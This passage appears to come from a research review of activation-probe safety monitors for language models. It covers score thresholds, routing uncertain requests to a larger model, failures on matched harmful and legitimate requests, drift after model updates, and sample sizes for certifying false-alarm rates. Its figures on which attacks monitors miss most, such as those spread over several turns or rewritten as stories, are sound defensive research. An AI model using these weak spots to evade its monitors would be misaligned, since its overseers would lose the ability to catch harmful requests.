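Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds by weighting each kind of error. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts 50, a missed attack counts 5, and a false alarm on a legitimate security question counts 2. They start by sending every request to the larger model, then let the probe classify more of them, working inward from both ends of the score range. At each step they move whichever threshold adds the least weighted error per call avoided. The middle band of scores, which still goes to the larger model, can therefore extend further on the side where the probe's mistakes carry more weight.

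The table compares their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the same requests from a written prompt.

| Error rate | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, legitimate security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks, short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, very long requests | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks, spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
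| Missed attacks, rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error over all test sets | 2.64% | 2.04% |

An ordinary attention probe trained on short requests missed 88% of attacks hidden in very long ones. The chosen probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so it can flag a short harmful passage however much harmless code surrounds it.

Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of requests sent to Flash as about 3% in one place and 8% in another. Sending more requests than this to Flash raised the error again, which suggests that the probe's extreme scores were more reliable than Flash's answers on the same requests. However, the error bars are wide and overlap, and Kramár and colleagues chose the best combination using the test data, which makes its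 error look slightly lower than it really is.

This is the clearest practical use of a graded score among these studies, but the score measures how certain the monitor is that a request is an attack, not how much harm it could do. Training used only "attack" and "benign" labels, so a request in the middle band could be a trivial prank or a devastating attack. To take severity into account, the router would need a second reading that measures it. It might then send a request with a 5% chance of being an attack to the larger model if the target is a power station, but let it through if the target is a personal blog.

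### Legitimate requests with high scores

Routing by score works only if the probe's mistakes fall in the middle band. They may not do so for the pairs of requests that Schwarz (2026) tested in *The Entanglement Wall*. Both requests in a pair are on the same topic and use similar terms, but one asks for harmful help and the other for something legitimate. For example, one might ask for help adapting a malicious program for an attack, and the other for help analysing the program while responding to an attack.

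Schwarz fitted a difference-of-means direction as a probe in each of five models, using 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions, and set the thresholds to catch about 95% of other harmful requests. On a broad test set, the probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 and blocked at most 1.2% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. On the main set of 70 matched pairs, AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. At the same thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

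Within each pair, the harmful request usually scored higher (83% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model). But a monitor applies the same threshold to every request. Suppose the harmful and legitimate requests score 0.9 and 0.8 in one pair, and 0.6 and 0.5 in another. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but a threshold low enough to catch the one at 0.6 also blocks the legitimate request at 0.8. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the two error rates (harmful requests missed and legitimate requests blocked) was still 23% to 33%.

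Other ways of fitting the probe changed which errors it made.

| Probe and training data | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, broad data | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Logistic and non-linear classifiers, broad data | 20–67% | 0–21% |
| Methods using the covariance of activations, 43 hand-checked categories | 87–97% | 13–26% |

The last row shows that better methods and data can help a lot, but the same probes caught only 56% to 91% of harmful requests in three other sets of pairs. Classifiers trained directly on matched pairs did best, with AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995. The activations contain the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but probes trained on obvious cases don't learn to use it. A classifier trained only on the words of matched pairs also reached an AUROC of 0.955, so much of the distinction is in the wording.

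These results are a problem for routing because the legitimate requests scored well above ordinary harmless ones. If a legitimate request scores above the upper threshold, the system will block it without sending it to the larger model. Operators can guard against this by including matched pairs in the data they use to set both thresholds.

Grading severity would not separate the pairs either. The malicious program is equally dangerous in both requests, but the answers differ in how likely they are to lead to harm. That likelihood depends partly on facts outside the conversation, such as whether the user has permission to test the network.

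### Thresholds after a model update

A threshold may stop working when the developer updates the model, because the probe then reads activations it was not trained on. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this on open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then switched to an updated model without changing the probe or the threshold.

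The largest change came between the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B. The false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC barely moved, from 0.917 to 0.911. Detection also rose, from 40% to 79%, because scores had gone up for harmful prompts too. A later update of the chat version reduced the false-positive rate to about one eighteenth of its previous level and detection from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUROC.

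A shift in all the scores can change a monitor's false-positive rate without changing how it ranks prompts. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1 to every score, the same threshold flags 9% of benign prompts. If the standard deviation of benign scores also grows by a fifth, it flags 13%. Shire and Kim found that the change in the mean and standard deviation of benign scores predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 tests.

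In the first set of nine comparisons, where most updates turned a base model into a chat model, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight. In the second set of nine, where most updates were to existing chat models, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The sets also differed in prompt format, so the kind of update may not be the reason for the difference.

Across all the layers tested in the first set, a rule based on AUROC caught only 2% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved after an update. A rule that estimated the new rate from the scores of stored benign prompts caught 92% of these cases and raised a false alarm in 10% of the others.

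Running 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold from their scores brought the false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target on average. This takes no new labels, but it requires the scores themselves, because a record of past alarms would not show where to put the new threshold. Resetting the threshold does not restore detection. For the Mistral chat model, the detection rate was 40% before the update and 35% after the threshold was reset.

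### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

Even without an update, an operator can only estimate the false-positive rate from a sample. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) asks how many harmless cases an operator needs to be 95% confident that the true rate is below a limit α.

The most cautious choice is to put the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases and raise an alarm only above it. This threshold is too low only if all m cases happened to miss the top share α of harmless scores, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. Keeping that probability at or below 5% requires

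m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

| Limit on the false-positive rate | Harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These sample sizes are minimums, and a threshold at the highest harmless score may miss many dangerous cases. More harmless cases allow a lower threshold with the same confidence. With 1,000 harmless cases and a 1% limit on false alarms, the operator can set the threshold at the fifth-highest score. Shire and Kim's thresholds were near the tenth-highest of 1,000, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 1% on average but not the same confidence that the rate is below 1%.

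Small test sets cannot accurately measure a false-alarm rate of 1%. The doctor–patient conversations in the high-stakes study include only 43 low-stakes test cases, so a single false alarm produces a rate of 2.3%.

Gao applied this method to data from the high-stakes study, using 69 harmless cases to set the thresholds. An activation probe had an AUROC of 0.945, but with a threshold certified for a 5% false-positive rate it detected only 50% of high-stakes cases. Combining the probe with features of the text raised detection to 64%. The actual false-positive rates were 1% or lower, so the thresholds were stricter than necessary. With more harmless cases, the same monitors could have used lower thresholds and probably detected more high-stakes cases.

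The guarantee holds only if future harmless cases resemble the sample. In AgentDojo, which tests AI agents on data containing hidden malicious instructions, thresholds certified for a 10% false-positive rate had rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new tasks. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce a rate of at least 18.7% less than 0.2% of the time, so the new tasks probably differed from the old ones.

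The cases must also be independent, which matters for agents because a monitor may check the same task many times. If each check has a false-positive rate p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5%, this is 40% for ten checks and 64% for 20. Checks on the same task are usually related, so the true figure may be lower. Gao avoids assuming that checks are independent by taking the highest harmless score from each task and treating it as one case. Certifying a 5% rate per task then requires at least 59 separate tasks, however many checks each contains. Another test, of agents operating a website, had only 23 harmless tasks. This was too few to certify even a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold.

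### Triage by probability and severity

When reviewers have time for only some of the flagged cases, they can rank them by expected harm and by how much of it a review would prevent:

priority = P(harm) × average severity if harm occurs × share of harm a review prevents

Severity here has to mean how bad the harm would be if it happened. Using grades that already take likelihood into account, such as OpenAI's four-level scale, would count likelihood twice.

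Suppose a service flags 950 requests in a day and reviewers can check 200 of them. Assume each review takes the same time and prevents all the harm from that request. The numbers below are invented.

| Kind of request | Number | Chance of harm | Severity | Expected harm per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 400 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Scam messages | 200 | 40% | 2 | 0.8 |
| Dangerous drug doses | 100 | 10% | 30 | 3 |
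| Attacks on a hospital network | 50 | 2% | 500 | 10 |
| Bioweapon plots for novels | 200 | 0.01% | 5,000 | 0.5 |

Reviewers who start with the highest probability spend the day on insults and prevent 18 units of harm. Those who start with the highest severity read 200 plots for novels and prevent 100 units. Those who start with the highest expected harm check all the hospital attacks and drug doses and 50 of the scams, and prevent 840 units.

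The result depends on very small probabilities. If the true chance of harm from a bioweapon plot is 0.1% rather than 0.01%, its expected harm is 5 units, and reviewers should check 150 of the plots instead of the drug doses and scams. Underestimating the probability this much would add only about 0.0002 to the expected calibration error (ECE) over the day's requests, so a probe could look very well calibrated even though three quarters of the reviews went to the wrong cases. The probability would also be hard to check directly, since a rate of 0.01% means an average of one harm per 10,000 similar requests.

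To use this method on real requests, an operator would need to measure or decide several things:

- **Chance of harm.** The operator needs outcomes, or careful expert estimates, for a random sample of real traffic that includes middling cases. A label such as "attack" records what a user asked for, not whether anyone was hurt.
- **Severity.** The operator needs human grades, and a test of the severity probe on unfamiliar kinds of harm.
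- **Distances between grades.** The operator has to choose these. The weights of 50, 5 and 2 in the Gemini study are a decision of this sort, though they apply to types of error and treat all missed attacks alike.
- **Effect of a review.** Reviewers make mistakes and some harms happen before they can act, so the operator has to measure how much harm a review prevents and how long it takes.
- **Error rates in use.** The operator should measure false alarms per task on enough independent harmless cases, including legitimate requests on dangerous topics, and repeat the measurement after each model update.
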